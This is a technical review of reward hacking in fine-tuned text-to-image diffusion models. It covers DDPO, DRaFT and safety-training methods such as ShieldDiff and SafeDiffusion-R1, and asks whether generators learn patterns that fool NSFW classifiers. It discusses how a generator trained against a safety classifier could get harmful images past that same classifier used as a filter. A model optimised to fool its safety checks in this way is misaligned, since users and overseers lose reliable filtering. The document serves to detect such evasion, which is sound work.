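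Another run by Ma and colleagues is a clearer case of reward hacking. They trained a reward model on the same 13,000 pictures, froze it, and used its gradient to fine-tune FLUX. After 50 updates, the UniGen-Bench score was 59.76 and the HPSv3 score, which wasn't used for training in this run, was 10.18. After 400 updates, they had fallen to 57.97 and 8.90, even though the trained reward had risen. Ma and colleagues attribute this to training the reward model on too little data. The run doesn't show whether the generator raised the reward through small or large changes.

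### Different ceilings and weak reward models

Ba and colleagues explain reward hacking without adversarial directions. Prompts differ in the highest reward that an acceptable picture can get, as they show by scoring 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts. But many methods minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x),$$

where the $R_k$ are rewards, the $w_k$ are their weights and $C$ is the same for every prompt. They argue that if no acceptable picture for a prompt can reach $C$, training pushes the generator towards unacceptable pictures that score higher.

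The constant can't be the cause, because it disappears from the gradient, $\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\sum_k w_k \nabla R_k$, and training would run the same way with $C = 0$. But the loss also has no stopping point, which could explain why hacking begins. Once the generator makes the best acceptable picture for a prompt, it can only gain more reward by making an unacceptable one. That extra reward might still come from an adversarial pattern, so the two explanations are compatible.

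Ba and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that different ceilings are the main problem. The researchers measured the share of pictures that beat the original model's on all four rewards. The best ordinary weighted sum reached 13.4%, while two simple versions that estimated the ceilings for each prompt reached 13.7% and 10.8%. The full method reached 17.1%, but it also drops reward models when GPT-4o finds signs of damage in the pictures.

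They also propose that reward models are easier to exploit when they predict human choices poorly. On two datasets of human preferences, CLIP predicted people's choices 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP about 88%. In a training run that used all four rewards, GPT-4o attributed damage to HPS at update 200 and to CLIP at update 600. It found no problem with ICT or HP through update 800. This broadly fits the proposal, although HPS was flagged before CLIP, the weakest predictor.

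Each reward model produced its own kind of damage, which was similar across training methods. HPS led to oversaturation and vertical stripes, and CLIP led to blurred, pixelated textures. These artifacts resemble universal adversarial patterns, which also work across many pictures and depend on the model they target, but the artifacts are visible.

One measurement doesn't fit the definition of reward hacking. Ba and colleagues followed a single prompt through training. Human experts judged that HPS began to cause hacking at update 200, but the average HPS score for that prompt fell from 0.256 at update 100 to 0.224 at update 500. If the reward falls along with the quality, the problem may be unstable training, at least for that prompt.

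### The same reward at every denoising step

Yan and colleagues attribute reward hacking to how training assigns reward to the denoising steps. They study methods such as DDPO, which learn from reward values alone and make the steps that led to high-reward pictures more likely. These methods give every step the finished picture's reward, even the early ones, when the picture is mostly noise. Yan and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts. Their own method uses a different reward in each of three stages and applies the preference reward only in the middle one.

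This explanation doesn't apply directly to ReFL, DRaFT or AlignProp, because the chain rule gives each step its own gradient. Part of it may still apply. Yan and colleagues expect that optimizing harder for the reward late in generation will mostly exaggerate details. That would make surface artifacts more likely with last-step gradients, although these gradients can also change the layout.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of using the same reward at every stage. At an aesthetic score near 6.0, DDPO's PickScore was 20.99, below the original model's 21.29, while the three-stage method reached 21.56. But that method also rewards variety in the middle stage and pulls late steps towards the original model's output. When Yan and colleagues trained on PickScore with a fixed variety bonus at every stage, they got nearly three quarters of the full method's gain in aesthetic score, so the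 division into stages probably explains only part of the benefit.

### From preference scores to a safety classifier

Kim and Sim say NSFW classifiers are beyond the scope of their paper, and nobody seems to have measured a safety classifier's sharpness during fine-tuning. But their definition of sharpness applies to any differentiable reward. With the negative logit as the reward, sharpness is roughly $\rho\,\|\nabla_v \ell\|$, where $\rho$ is the radius, $v$ is the picture and $\ell$ is its harm logit. In the linear example, sharpness is about 0.02 at their radius of 0.01, while the hidden pattern lowers the logit by about 3. A radius that works for preference models could therefore be far too small to reveal how easily a safety classifier can be fooled.

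Sharpness is better measured on the logit than on the probability. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the probability's gradient as the harm probability approaches 0, so sharpness measured this way would usually fall during successful training whether the generator had learned to draw clothes or to fool the classifier. A team that took low sharpness as a sign of safety could then conclude that a generator was safe when it had only learned to fool the classifier.

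The particular artifacts may not carry over either. Vivid colours can raise a preference score because people like them, but there is no obvious reason they would make a nudity classifier label a naked person as clothed. If a safety classifier has exploitable directions of its own, they may produce quite different patterns.

Earlier work on classifier guidance may be a better precedent than the preference experiments. In classifier guidance, a classifier's gradient steers the generator while it makes a picture, without changing the generator's weights. Kim and Sim cite studies in which ordinary classifiers made the pictures worse and classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples reduced the problem. Because those studies changed the classifier, they test the adversarial explanation more directly than a correlation over a training run does.

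Kim and Sim consider it impractical to build an equally resistant preference model, because this would take a very capable model and a lot of labelled data. The obstacle may be smaller for nudity, since a more resistant version of LAION's NSFW detector already exists. A team could fine-tune one copy of a generator against the ordinary detector and another against the resistant one, then have people check which pictures still contain nudity. People would agree on that more readily than on which of two pictures looks better, so the experiment could avoid much of the uncertainty of using one reward model to judge another.

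## Do policy-gradient methods such as DDPO avoid the problem?

Policy-gradient fine-tuning probably makes a faint adversarial pattern harder to learn, because it never calculates how the classifier's score depends on each pixel. But it doesn't prevent reward hacking. It optimizes the same objective as direct reward-gradient fine-tuning, only more slowly, and generators trained this way have learned visible tricks that raise the reward. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on a safety classifier.

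### How DDPO turns a score into a weight update

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats denoising as a series of decisions. At each step $t$, the model chooses the next latent, $x_{t-1}$, based on the prompt $c$, the step number and the current latent $x_t$. It receives a reward only for the finished image.

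The method learns by comparing different decisions, so the decisions need some randomness. Standard DDIM has none after the starting noise. DDPO therefore uses a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \tau_t z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \mathbf{I}).$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the next latent without the fresh noise, and $\tau_t$ sets how much noise the sampler adds. This makes the probability of each decision easy to compute:

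$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2}{2\tau_t^2} + \text{const}.$$

The goal is again the highest average reward. A change in the weights affects that average by making some denoising runs more likely and others less likely. The gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p \nabla \log p$, so the gradient of the average reward is the average of the reward times the gradient of the run's log-probability. The probability of a whole run is the product of its step probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

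$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right].$$

Putting in the Gaussian formula gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{\tau_t} \left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} z_t \right].$$

The classifier contributes a single number, $r$. The update doesn't include its pixel gradient $\partial \ell / \partial v$, the decoder's factor, or the product of Jacobians that makes full backpropagation unstable. Each update changes the weights to make the random noise from high-scoring pictures more likely and the noise from low-scoring ones less likely.

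Black and colleagues subtract the prompt's average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient, because the noise $z_t$ averages to zero, but it makes the estimate vary much less. They generate 256 pictures per round, and their preferred version makes four updates from each round. It multiplies each step's term by $p_\theta / p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ to correct for the pictures having come from slightly older weights. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than 0.0001 away from 1.

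Since DDPO needs only the classifier's score, a team could use it with a classifier they can't backpropagate through, such as OpenAI's moderation API. DDPO is still used as a baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), memory limits restricted it to two denoising steps per image.

### Does leaving out the pixel gradient help?

It would be wrong to conclude that DDPO can't follow the classifier's gradient because it never computes it. On average, it does follow it. For Gaussian noise $z$ and a smooth function $f$,

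$$\mathbb{E}\big[z\, f(x + \tau z)\big] = \tau\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \tau z)\big].$$

Multiplying a function's value by the noise and averaging the results therefore gives the function's average gradient. Because this applies at every denoising step, DDPO's average update equals the one that full backpropagation would give with the same noisy sampler. If a hidden pattern lowers the harm score, both methods have some tendency to move the generator towards it.

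In practice, DDPO has to estimate this average from a limited number of pictures. In the linear example, random changes of the same size as the hidden pattern moved the harm logit by only about 0.008. Suppose the pictures for a prompt also differ in content, with a towel in one and none in another, and that this typically moves the logit by 2. The reward's correlation with the hidden pattern is then about 0.004. DDPO would need roughly $1/0.004^2$, or 62,500, pictures to distinguish that correlation from chance, while backpropagation finds the direction from one picture.

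This estimate is rough because it treats the fine variation as independent from pixel to pixel, while a generator's real variation has more structure. If skin texture or painting style differs visibly between pictures and changes the logit by a whole unit, DDPO will learn it quickly. If this argument is right, DDPO should favour changes in content and visible artifacts over imperceptible ones, but no one has tested this with a safety classifier.

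The reliance on sampling also limits real improvement. Black and colleagues trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model never drew successfully. They say that training on this prompt alone would probably not have helped, because no picture would have earned a higher reward for getting it right. The pictures improved because learning from other prompts carried over.

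An explicit prompt could cause the same difficulty in a safety run. If the generator draws a naked person every time, DDPO has no clothed pictures to reinforce. The scores will still vary with pose, lighting, style and texture, and DDPO will reinforce whichever of these the classifier scores as less harmful. Mixing in prompts that sometimes produce clothed people might help, if what the generator learns from them carries over to the explicit ones.

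### Speed and reward hacking

In 2023, Clark and colleagues compared the speed of DRaFT and DDPO on 45 animal prompts, using the LAION aesthetic predictor, a linear model on top of CLIP that rates pictures from 1 to 10. DRaFT maximised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Black and colleagues provided the DDPO result in correspondence because a bug had affected the results in their original paper. If the factor of 200 refers to reward queries, DRaFT needed fewer than 250 to match the score DDPO reached with 50,000.

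A faster method also exploits the reward's flaws sooner. In Clark and colleagues' runs, the pictures improved before they lost their variety. Suppose that repeating one picture starts to increase the reward once the aesthetic score reaches 8. A DRaFT run could get there within minutes, while a DDPO run that stops at 7.4 never would. The DDPO pictures would look better, but only because training stopped before reaching that score.

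Slow training gives a team more time to notice that something is wrong. Black and colleagues looked through their saved models and picked the last one before each run began to deteriorate. This works for visible damage but would not catch an imperceptible pattern.

They also found that DDPO can start over-optimising fairly early. In one run they trained on ImageReward with four prompts and used the aesthetic score as a separate check. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. Black and colleagues describe this as neither severe nor unreasonably fast. The fall might also reflect a real trade-off, since a picture with the right number of wolves isn't necessarily prettier.

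### Are gradient methods more prone to reward hacking?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesized in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* also describes this explanation as a hypothesis.

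Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts from real users. Their method is a version of DDPO that also trains on real pictures with the original denoising loss, to limit over-optimisation. They compared it with ReFL, DRaFT-LV and two methods that don't use reward gradients, RAFT and reward-weighted training. RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes the generator on its own best-scoring pictures, while reward-weighted training gives more weight to high-scoring pictures from the original model. Five people judged each pair of pictures for 400 prompts.

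| Method | Uses reward gradients | Also trains on real pictures | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Rank by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | no | yes | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | no | yes | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT-LV | yes | no | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | yes | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | no | yes | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

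The comparison with DRaFT is the best evidence for the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues' method and DRaFT reached almost the same ImageReward score, but DRaFT lowered the aesthetic score relative to the original model, while Zhang and colleagues' method raised it. People also preferred Zhang and colleagues' method. On a second set of prompts, however, DRaFT's aesthetic score was slightly above the original model's.

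The two runs differed in more than their use of gradients. DRaFT was the only method that didn't also train on real pictures. It trained LoRA weights, with a learning rate 25 times as high and less than a fifth as many pictures per update. Any of these differences could have affected picture quality.

The missing training on real pictures matters most, because DRaFT never had it and Zhang and colleagues' own policy-gradient method also produced artifacts when they tested it without that training. After the same number of updates, the pictures had grainy artifacts and looked less realistic. One of the prompts they show, "A portrait of a PR person", comes from their tests of skin-tone diversity, so the reward in that run may have included a skin-tone classifier. That would make it closer to a safety run than most preference experiments are.

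ReFL trained on real pictures, and its images still became over-detailed and noisy. But it also raised ImageReward by about 1.12, compared with 0.68 for Zhang and colleagues' method. Optimising a flawed reward further usually leads a generator to exploit it more, whichever algorithm is used. ReFL's aesthetic score was also higher than the original model's, so that score doesn't show the damage Zhang and colleagues saw in the pictures.

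Access to reward gradients alone doesn't explain the results for the other two methods. RAFT uses none, but it diverged during training and people ranked it last. People ranked reward-weighted training second, and it had one of the smallest gains in reward, which fits the idea that people dislike heavily optimised pictures.

The difference in speed also looks smaller in this experiment. DRaFT's reward levelled off after 8.4 hours, and that of Zhang and colleagues' policy-gradient method after 12.1. If each reported step is one batch, DRaFT took roughly 1.5 million images and the policy-gradient method 2 million. These figures measure the time until the reward stopped rising, not the time to reach a given score, so they don't contradict the factor of 200. But they suggest that DRaFT's advantage on 45 animal prompts may not hold in large runs.

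### The same optimum for every algorithm

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that maximising the average reward leads to the same result however the optimisation works. If the generator can produce any distribution of pictures, the best distribution for a prompt puts all its probability on the picture with the highest reward:

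$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) = \delta(x_0 - x_0^*), \qquad x_0^* = \arg\max_{x_0} r(x_0, c),$$

where $\delta$ denotes a distribution concentrated on a single point. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, and it only equals that value if every picture reaches it. If several pictures tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good.

The lemma applies to both DDPO and DRaFT because they maximise the same average reward. Jena and colleagues describe both families of methods as vulnerable to reward hacking. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses loss of variety under reinforcement learning.

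Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" here to mean a loss of variety, not fooling a classifier. They conclude that it comes from the objective and not from flaws in the reward. Even if the safety score were perfect, a fully optimised generator might draw the same safe image of a clothed person every time. The lemma predicts an adversarial artifact only if the classifier has exploitable directions. In that case, the image with the lowest harm logit would probably contain whatever pattern lowers the logit most, perhaps on top of harmless content.

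Real training also stops well before this optimum. The lemma assumes an unrestricted generator, but LoRA and a limited number of updates restrict it a great deal. Two algorithms with the same optimum can produce very different images before they reach it, and a safety team will use a model from this intermediate stage.

### Misspelled numbers and other tricks

The clearest case of a policy gradient fooling a recognition model comes from Black and colleagues' own paper. Their reward used LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, and a text-comparison score that measured how well its description of each picture matched the prompt. When they trained on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

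Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, in which writing in a picture misleads a model about what the picture shows. DDPO produced it without any gradient from LLaVA. Image generators sometimes draw letter-like shapes, so training probably only had to reinforce shapes that already appeared by chance. The writing is plainly visible, as the sampling argument would predict. Many safety classifiers are built on CLIP, which is known to be vulnerable to writing in pictures, so fine-tuning against one could conceivably produce misleading labels written over nudity, though there is no known report of this.

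Other prompts in the LLaVA experiments asked for animals doing everyday activities. The pictures came to match these prompts much better, but nearly all became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that such scenes are more often drawn than photographed in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily. If the second explanation is right, the style changed because cartoons earned higher rewards from LLaVA. A nudity classifier that often misses nudity in artistic pictures could similarly push a generator towards artistic styles.

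DDPO can also produce fine texture. When Black and colleagues rewarded large JPEG file sizes, the generator added high-frequency noise and sharp edges, and eventually its pictures contained nothing recognisable. This doesn't show that DDPO could learn an adversarial pattern, because almost any noise makes a JPEG file larger, while a classifier responds strongly only to noise with the right structure.

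### Reward hacking in a 2026 study

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* gives the most systematic account of how reinforcement learning affects generated images. The generator was Janus-Pro, which builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, rather than by diffusion. The researchers trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a model called ORM that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO.

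Each reward mostly improved the measures closest to it. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised those scores while aesthetic and preference scores fell. Training on HPSv2 did the reverse, and its measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Images from HPSv2 training became oversaturated, while the other two rewards led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Distorted shapes, duplicated limbs and merged objects, such as a human body with a bear's head, appeared under all three rewards.

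They then tested whether reward models give lower scores to pictures with such damage. In each of 202 pairs, one picture had artifacts and the other didn't. A model was right if it scored the clean picture higher, and a tie counted as half right. ImageReward did best among the existing models at 68%. HPSv2 got 53% and the aesthetic predictor 42%, which is worse than guessing. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs.

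Their remedy, ArtifactReward, queries a vision-language model on whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as an extra reward. They used about 200 example pictures to improve the wording of the question automatically, without retraining the model. ArtifactReward scored the undamaged picture higher in 80% of the pairs. The table gives GPT-4o's realism scores for two sizes of Janus-Pro with and without ArtifactReward.

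| Reward | Smaller model | Smaller, with ArtifactReward | Larger model | Larger, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case but usually lowered the aesthetic score somewhat. The results without it are less clear evidence of reward hacking, since all four rewards made the smaller model's pictures more realistic than the original's, and only two made the larger model's pictures less realistic. The researchers also report that ordinary training didn't meaningfully raise the ArtifactReward score. This could mean that the rewards left the generator's existing flaws in place but didn't add new ones.

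The study shows that avoiding reward gradients doesn't guarantee images without artifacts. But all its runs used reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether direct reward gradients would have done worse. The artifacts it describes are also visible structural errors, and none of the rewards came from a safety classifier.

### Safety training by reinforcement learning

At least two published methods use policy gradients to train a generator's weights for safety. (Han and Lee also use reinforcement learning, but they leave the generator frozen.) The earlier of the two, *ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024), trains Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO. Its reward combines NudeNet's detections, weighted by how revealing each body part is, with a CLIP score for how well the image matches the prompt. Without the CLIP score, image quality and prompt matching both got worse.

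Han and colleagues report that 97.6% to 97.8% of the pictures from three sets of risky prompts contained no detected nudity. On ordinary prompts, the CLIP score fell only slightly, from 26.39 to 26.25, and the aesthetic score rose. A standard measure of distance from real pictures worsened from 19.6 to 24.6.

These safety figures come from NudeNet, which also supplied the reward, so a generator that had learned to fool NudeNet would score as well as one that had stopped producing nudity. Han and colleagues attacked the generator with prompts designed to get past safety measures and checked by hand the 3.3% of images that NudeNet flagged. They found that all of these were false positives. But a fooled classifier would miss nudity, so the images that needed checking were the 96.7% that NudeNet did not flag.

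Another ShieldDiff test offers some indirect evidence against a hidden pattern. The fine-tuned generator reworked 800 pictures made with the prompt "a photo of a nude person", five times each. NudeNet's detection scores for exposed body parts in the results added up to about 1.29, compared with 1.46 for SafeGen and 1.56 for ESD, two other safety methods. If ShieldDiff had learned a pattern that hides nudity from NudeNet in any picture, the total should have been close to zero. But there is no figure for the original generator, and reworking a picture skips some of the early denoising steps, so the test doesn't rule out a weaker or more specific pattern.

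*SafeDiffusion-R1*, from May 2026, uses a method called GRPO. Like DDPO, GRPO learns from reward values alone, but it generates several pictures for each prompt and compares each one with the average of its group. The reward doesn't come from a trained safety classifier. The researchers take the text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of safe and unsafe descriptions from HPSv2, which is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a safety direction $u$. If a prompt's embedding $z_T$ points away from $u$, the reward for a picture with embedding $z_I$ is

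$$r = \frac{z_I \cdot (z_T + \alpha u)}{\|z_T + \alpha u\|} = \frac{z_I \cdot z_T + \alpha\, z_I \cdot u}{\|z_T + \alpha u\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. The right-hand side shows that the reward is the ordinary match with the prompt plus $\alpha$ times $z_I \cdot u$. The denominator is the same for every picture from a prompt, so the comparison within the group cancels it.

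The term $z_I \cdot u$ is effectively a linear safety classifier on the picture's embedding, even though nobody trained it as one. A generator could therefore exploit it in the same ways as an ordinary NSFW classifier. The other term still rewards pictures for matching the unsafe prompt, so $\alpha$ must be large enough to outweigh that reward.

The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9% to 18.07%, and NudeNet's detections fell by 98%. The score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. The improvement extended to seven categories of harm, even though most versions of the method used only nudity prompts in training.

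This reward did not use NudeNet, so NudeNet served as a held-out classifier, which makes the result more convincing than ShieldDiff's. A hidden pattern that exploited HPSv2 would also have to work on NudeNet in nearly every picture to cause such a drop. The universal patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found transferred to other networks less reliably than that.

A visible change of style could still account for part of the fall in NudeNet's count. Clark and colleagues found that training on HPSv2 tends to make pictures more colourful and less photorealistic. If the generator shifted from photographs towards paintings, in which safety classifiers often miss nudity, the count could fall further than the nudity did. The main results are detection counts and benchmark scores, which don't measure artifacts.

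### The missing comparison

To test whether policy gradients are safer, someone would have to train the same generator against the same classifier, once with policy gradients and once with the classifier's own gradients, and compare the results at equal reward. Both runs should use the same prompts, including explicit ones, the same noisy sampler and the same LoRA size. Either both or neither should also train on real pictures, because Zhang and colleagues found that this affects artifacts.

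Each run would continue until the average harm logit on new prompts reached the same value, for example −2. People who didn't know which run each picture came from would then count the pictures that still contained nudity. Repeating the count at several such values would show whether one method starts to fool the classifier earlier than the other.

More nudity in the DRaFT pictures at the same harm score would support Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis for safety training. If the counts were similar, the choice of method would mostly affect how soon problems appear. Including both full-chain and last-step DRaFT would help, because only the full-chain gradient has the same average as DDPO's. A difference between the two versions would suggest that the cause is the shortened gradient rather than gradient access itself.

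Computing power doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Black and colleagues' DDPO runs generated 50,000 images in about four hours on a large TPU cluster, and small DRaFT runs need far less computing power.

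## How can a real safety gain be told from a fooled classifier?

The most reliable way to tell a real safety gain from a fooled classifier is to have people look at the pictures, especially those the classifier scores as harmless. Automatic tests can show which pictures deserve a closer look and why a score is low, but an adversarial artifact can get past any of them. Nobody seems to have run a full set of such tests on a generator trained with a safety classifier's gradient, so the protocol in this section is partly a proposal.

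### When the reward is also the filter

A good safety classifier takes effort to build, so a team may well use the same one to train the generator and to filter its pictures. A generator that has learned to fool the classifier would then get harmful pictures past the filter too. This is an inference from the set-up, with no known report of it happening.

In a hypothetical example, suppose 60% of the pictures from a set of risky prompts contain nudity, and the filter catches 90% of those. It blocks 54% of all pictures and lets through 6% that contain nudity. After fine-tuning, it blocks only 6%, which is consistent with two very different outcomes. If the generator has really changed, about 6.7% of its pictures contain nudity and fewer than 1% get through. If it has learned to fool the filter, 60% still contain nudity and 54% get through, nine times as many as before.

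A separate filter helps only to the extent that the artifact doesn't fool it as well.

### Matched pairs of pictures

The protocol starts by generating each test picture twice from the same prompt and random seed, once with the weights from before fine-tuning and once with the weights from after. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that the safety of a picture can vary with the seed for the same prompt, so without matched seeds, some of the apparent effect of training could be luck. The prompts should be absent from the generator's training data and include explicit, ambiguous and harmless ones.

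Pairing doesn't separate the three outcomes by itself, but it makes the other tests more precise. A single pair can mislead, because fine-tuning often changes the early denoising steps, which may give the new picture a different pose or background for reasons unrelated to safety.

Ideally, the other tests would give these results for a picture whose harm score has fallen:

| Outcome | Human label | Held-out classifier | Score after mild blur | Difference from the old picture |
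|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic change | Harmless | Low | Stays low | Large, in the shape of clothes or objects |
| Visible artifact | Harmful, looks odd | High | Rises if the texture is fine | Visible texture |
| Imperceptible artifact | Harmful, looks normal | High | Rises | Faint, often fine-grained |

### Human labels

Human labels separate semantic change from artifacts, both visible and imperceptible. Labellers shouldn't know which weights made a picture, and most of the pictures they see should have low harm scores, since a fooled classifier's errors would be among those. Also asking labellers whether anything looks odd helps to tell visible artifacts from imperceptible ones.

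A sample of a few dozen pictures is too small. If 10% of the low-scoring pictures contained nudity, a random sample of 30 would have a 4% chance of containing none. A clean sample of 30 therefore only rules out rates above roughly 10%, and ruling out rates above roughly 1% takes a clean sample of 300.

People also disagree about what is harmful. For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues had two people label each picture and brought in a third when they differed. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

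$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Their value of 0.47 is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. It covers 11 categories of harm, and a narrow question such as "are genitals visible?" should do better.

Damaged pictures need a label separate from "safe" and "unsafe", because a classifier can count them as safe. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion models with image generators built on language models. The researchers took 50 unsafe prompts from the message board 4chan and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced garbled shapes or stray text in 80.0% of its pictures from unsafe prompts and 75.5% of those from harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation API labelled 99.4% of all the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts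 as safe.

A classifier may well be right to label a garbled picture safe, since such pictures usually aren't harmful. But this means that a generator broken by fine-tuning would get an excellent safety score. When Leng and colleagues translated another set of unsafe prompts into Chinese, the two diffusion models they tested had an unsafe rate of zero because they didn't understand the prompts. Testing with harmless prompts exposes this failure, since a broken generator will usually draw those badly too.

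### Blur, compression and noise

The next test is to alter each picture slightly and score it again with the training classifier. Mild blur, resizing and JPEG compression all remove some fine detail. The harm score should rise if a faint, fine pattern was keeping it low, but it should stay low if the picture really shows a clothed person. The test is therefore best at distinguishing imperceptible artifacts from changes in what the picture shows.

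The result needs to be compared with scores for ordinary pictures, because these alterations change those too. Suppose mild blur raises the harm logit of the new pictures from −3 to 0.8. That is suspicious if the same blur raises the logit of the original generator's clothed figures only from −3 to −2.9. If blur raises both by the same amount, the classifier is bad at blurred pictures.

Adding noise is probably less useful. In the earlier linear example, random noise barely moves the logit, so it doesn't cancel a hidden pattern. A real classifier isn't linear, so noise may disrupt some patterns, but a score that changes little under noise is still weak evidence of a real change.

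Strong noise has the opposite problem. It can hide nudity from the classifier, as the earlier noise tests on NudeNet showed. A test that looks for rising harm scores could miss an artifact because the noise lowers those scores. Qu and colleagues found that conventional classifiers kept at least 99.9% of their correct labels when noise was limited to 0.01 of the pixel range. Noise that mild should cause few false alarms, but it may be too weak to disrupt a learned pattern.

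If the team shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels during training, any pattern the generator learned already works after that step. Resizing the images to a different size or with a different method is therefore a better test. Coarse textures can survive all of these alterations, so a stable score doesn't rule out a visible artifact.

### The difference image

Subtracting the old picture from the new one gives the difference image, $d = v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}$. If training has added clothes, the difference should be large and shaped like clothes. A faint pattern will look almost uniformly grey until someone increases the contrast. A Fourier transform shows how much of the difference lies in broad shapes and how much in fine detail.

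Neither result is conclusive. Fine detail can be harmless, since the JPEG experiment by Clark and colleagues filled pictures with it without fooling any classifier. An adversarial pattern can also consist of broad, faint patches. If the pose has changed, the outlines of both figures will obscure everything else in the difference image.

LoRA offers a way to compare the original and fine-tuned models' pictures even when fine-tuning changes the pose. Clark and colleagues multiplied the LoRA weights by factors below 1 and found that the pictures changed smoothly from the original model's to the fine-tuned model's. A team could raise the factor from 0 in small steps and record the harm score each time. If the score drops sharply while the picture still looks the same, the cause is probably an imperceptible artifact. If the score falls as clothes appear, the safety gain is probably real, although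 an adversarial pattern could be growing at the same time.

A more direct test is to split the difference between the old and new pictures into a smooth part and a fine part, add only the fine part to the old picture, and score the result. If a viewer still sees the same nudity but the harm score drops by several logits, the fine detail is fooling the classifier. The test works best on pairs with nearly identical layouts. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the fine pattern may only work in combination with other changes.

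### Held-out classifiers

A held-out classifier can distinguish real changes in image content from artifacts that fool only the training classifier. It can check far more images than people can, but it may miss nudity because of its own flaws or because the same artifact fools it too.

In *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a harm model on top of CLIP, using labels from GPT-4o. They combined its scores with PickScore to decide which picture in each training pair the generator should prefer. The generator learned from those pairs and never received the harm model's gradient, which should make a hidden pattern less likely.

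The test used fixed seeds and NudeNet, which had no part in the harm model. On one set of sexual prompts, NudeNet's detections fell by 85%, from 1,993 to 303. These totals include feet, bellies and armpits, which made up half of the detections before training and 78% afterwards. Detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell by 93%, from 992 to 68.

This is fairly good evidence of a real change, because the detector has a different architecture and different training data. The evidence would be stronger if people also labeled the pictures in which NudeNet found nothing.

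### Why agreement can mean little

Four of the five conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench use CLIP to turn a picture into a list of features. NudeNet is the exception, with a network called Xception. Suppose two of the CLIP classifiers use the same frozen version of CLIP, $\phi$, and each adds only a linear layer:

$$\ell_A = w_A^\top \phi(v) + b_A, \qquad \ell_B = w_B^\top \phi(v) + b_B.$$

An artifact that changes the features by $\Delta$ changes the two logits by $w_A^\top \Delta$ and $w_B^\top \Delta$. Both layers detect nudity, so their weights probably point in similar directions. If the weights have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, an artifact that moves the features directly against $w_A$ lowers the second logit 80% as much as the first. Both classifiers would then score the picture as safer when it was not.

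*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* has a related example with preference models. In its HPSv2 run, the aesthetic score rose along with HPSv2, and both use CLIP. PickScore also comes from CLIP but didn't rise consistently, so a shared backbone makes agreement more likely without guaranteeing it.

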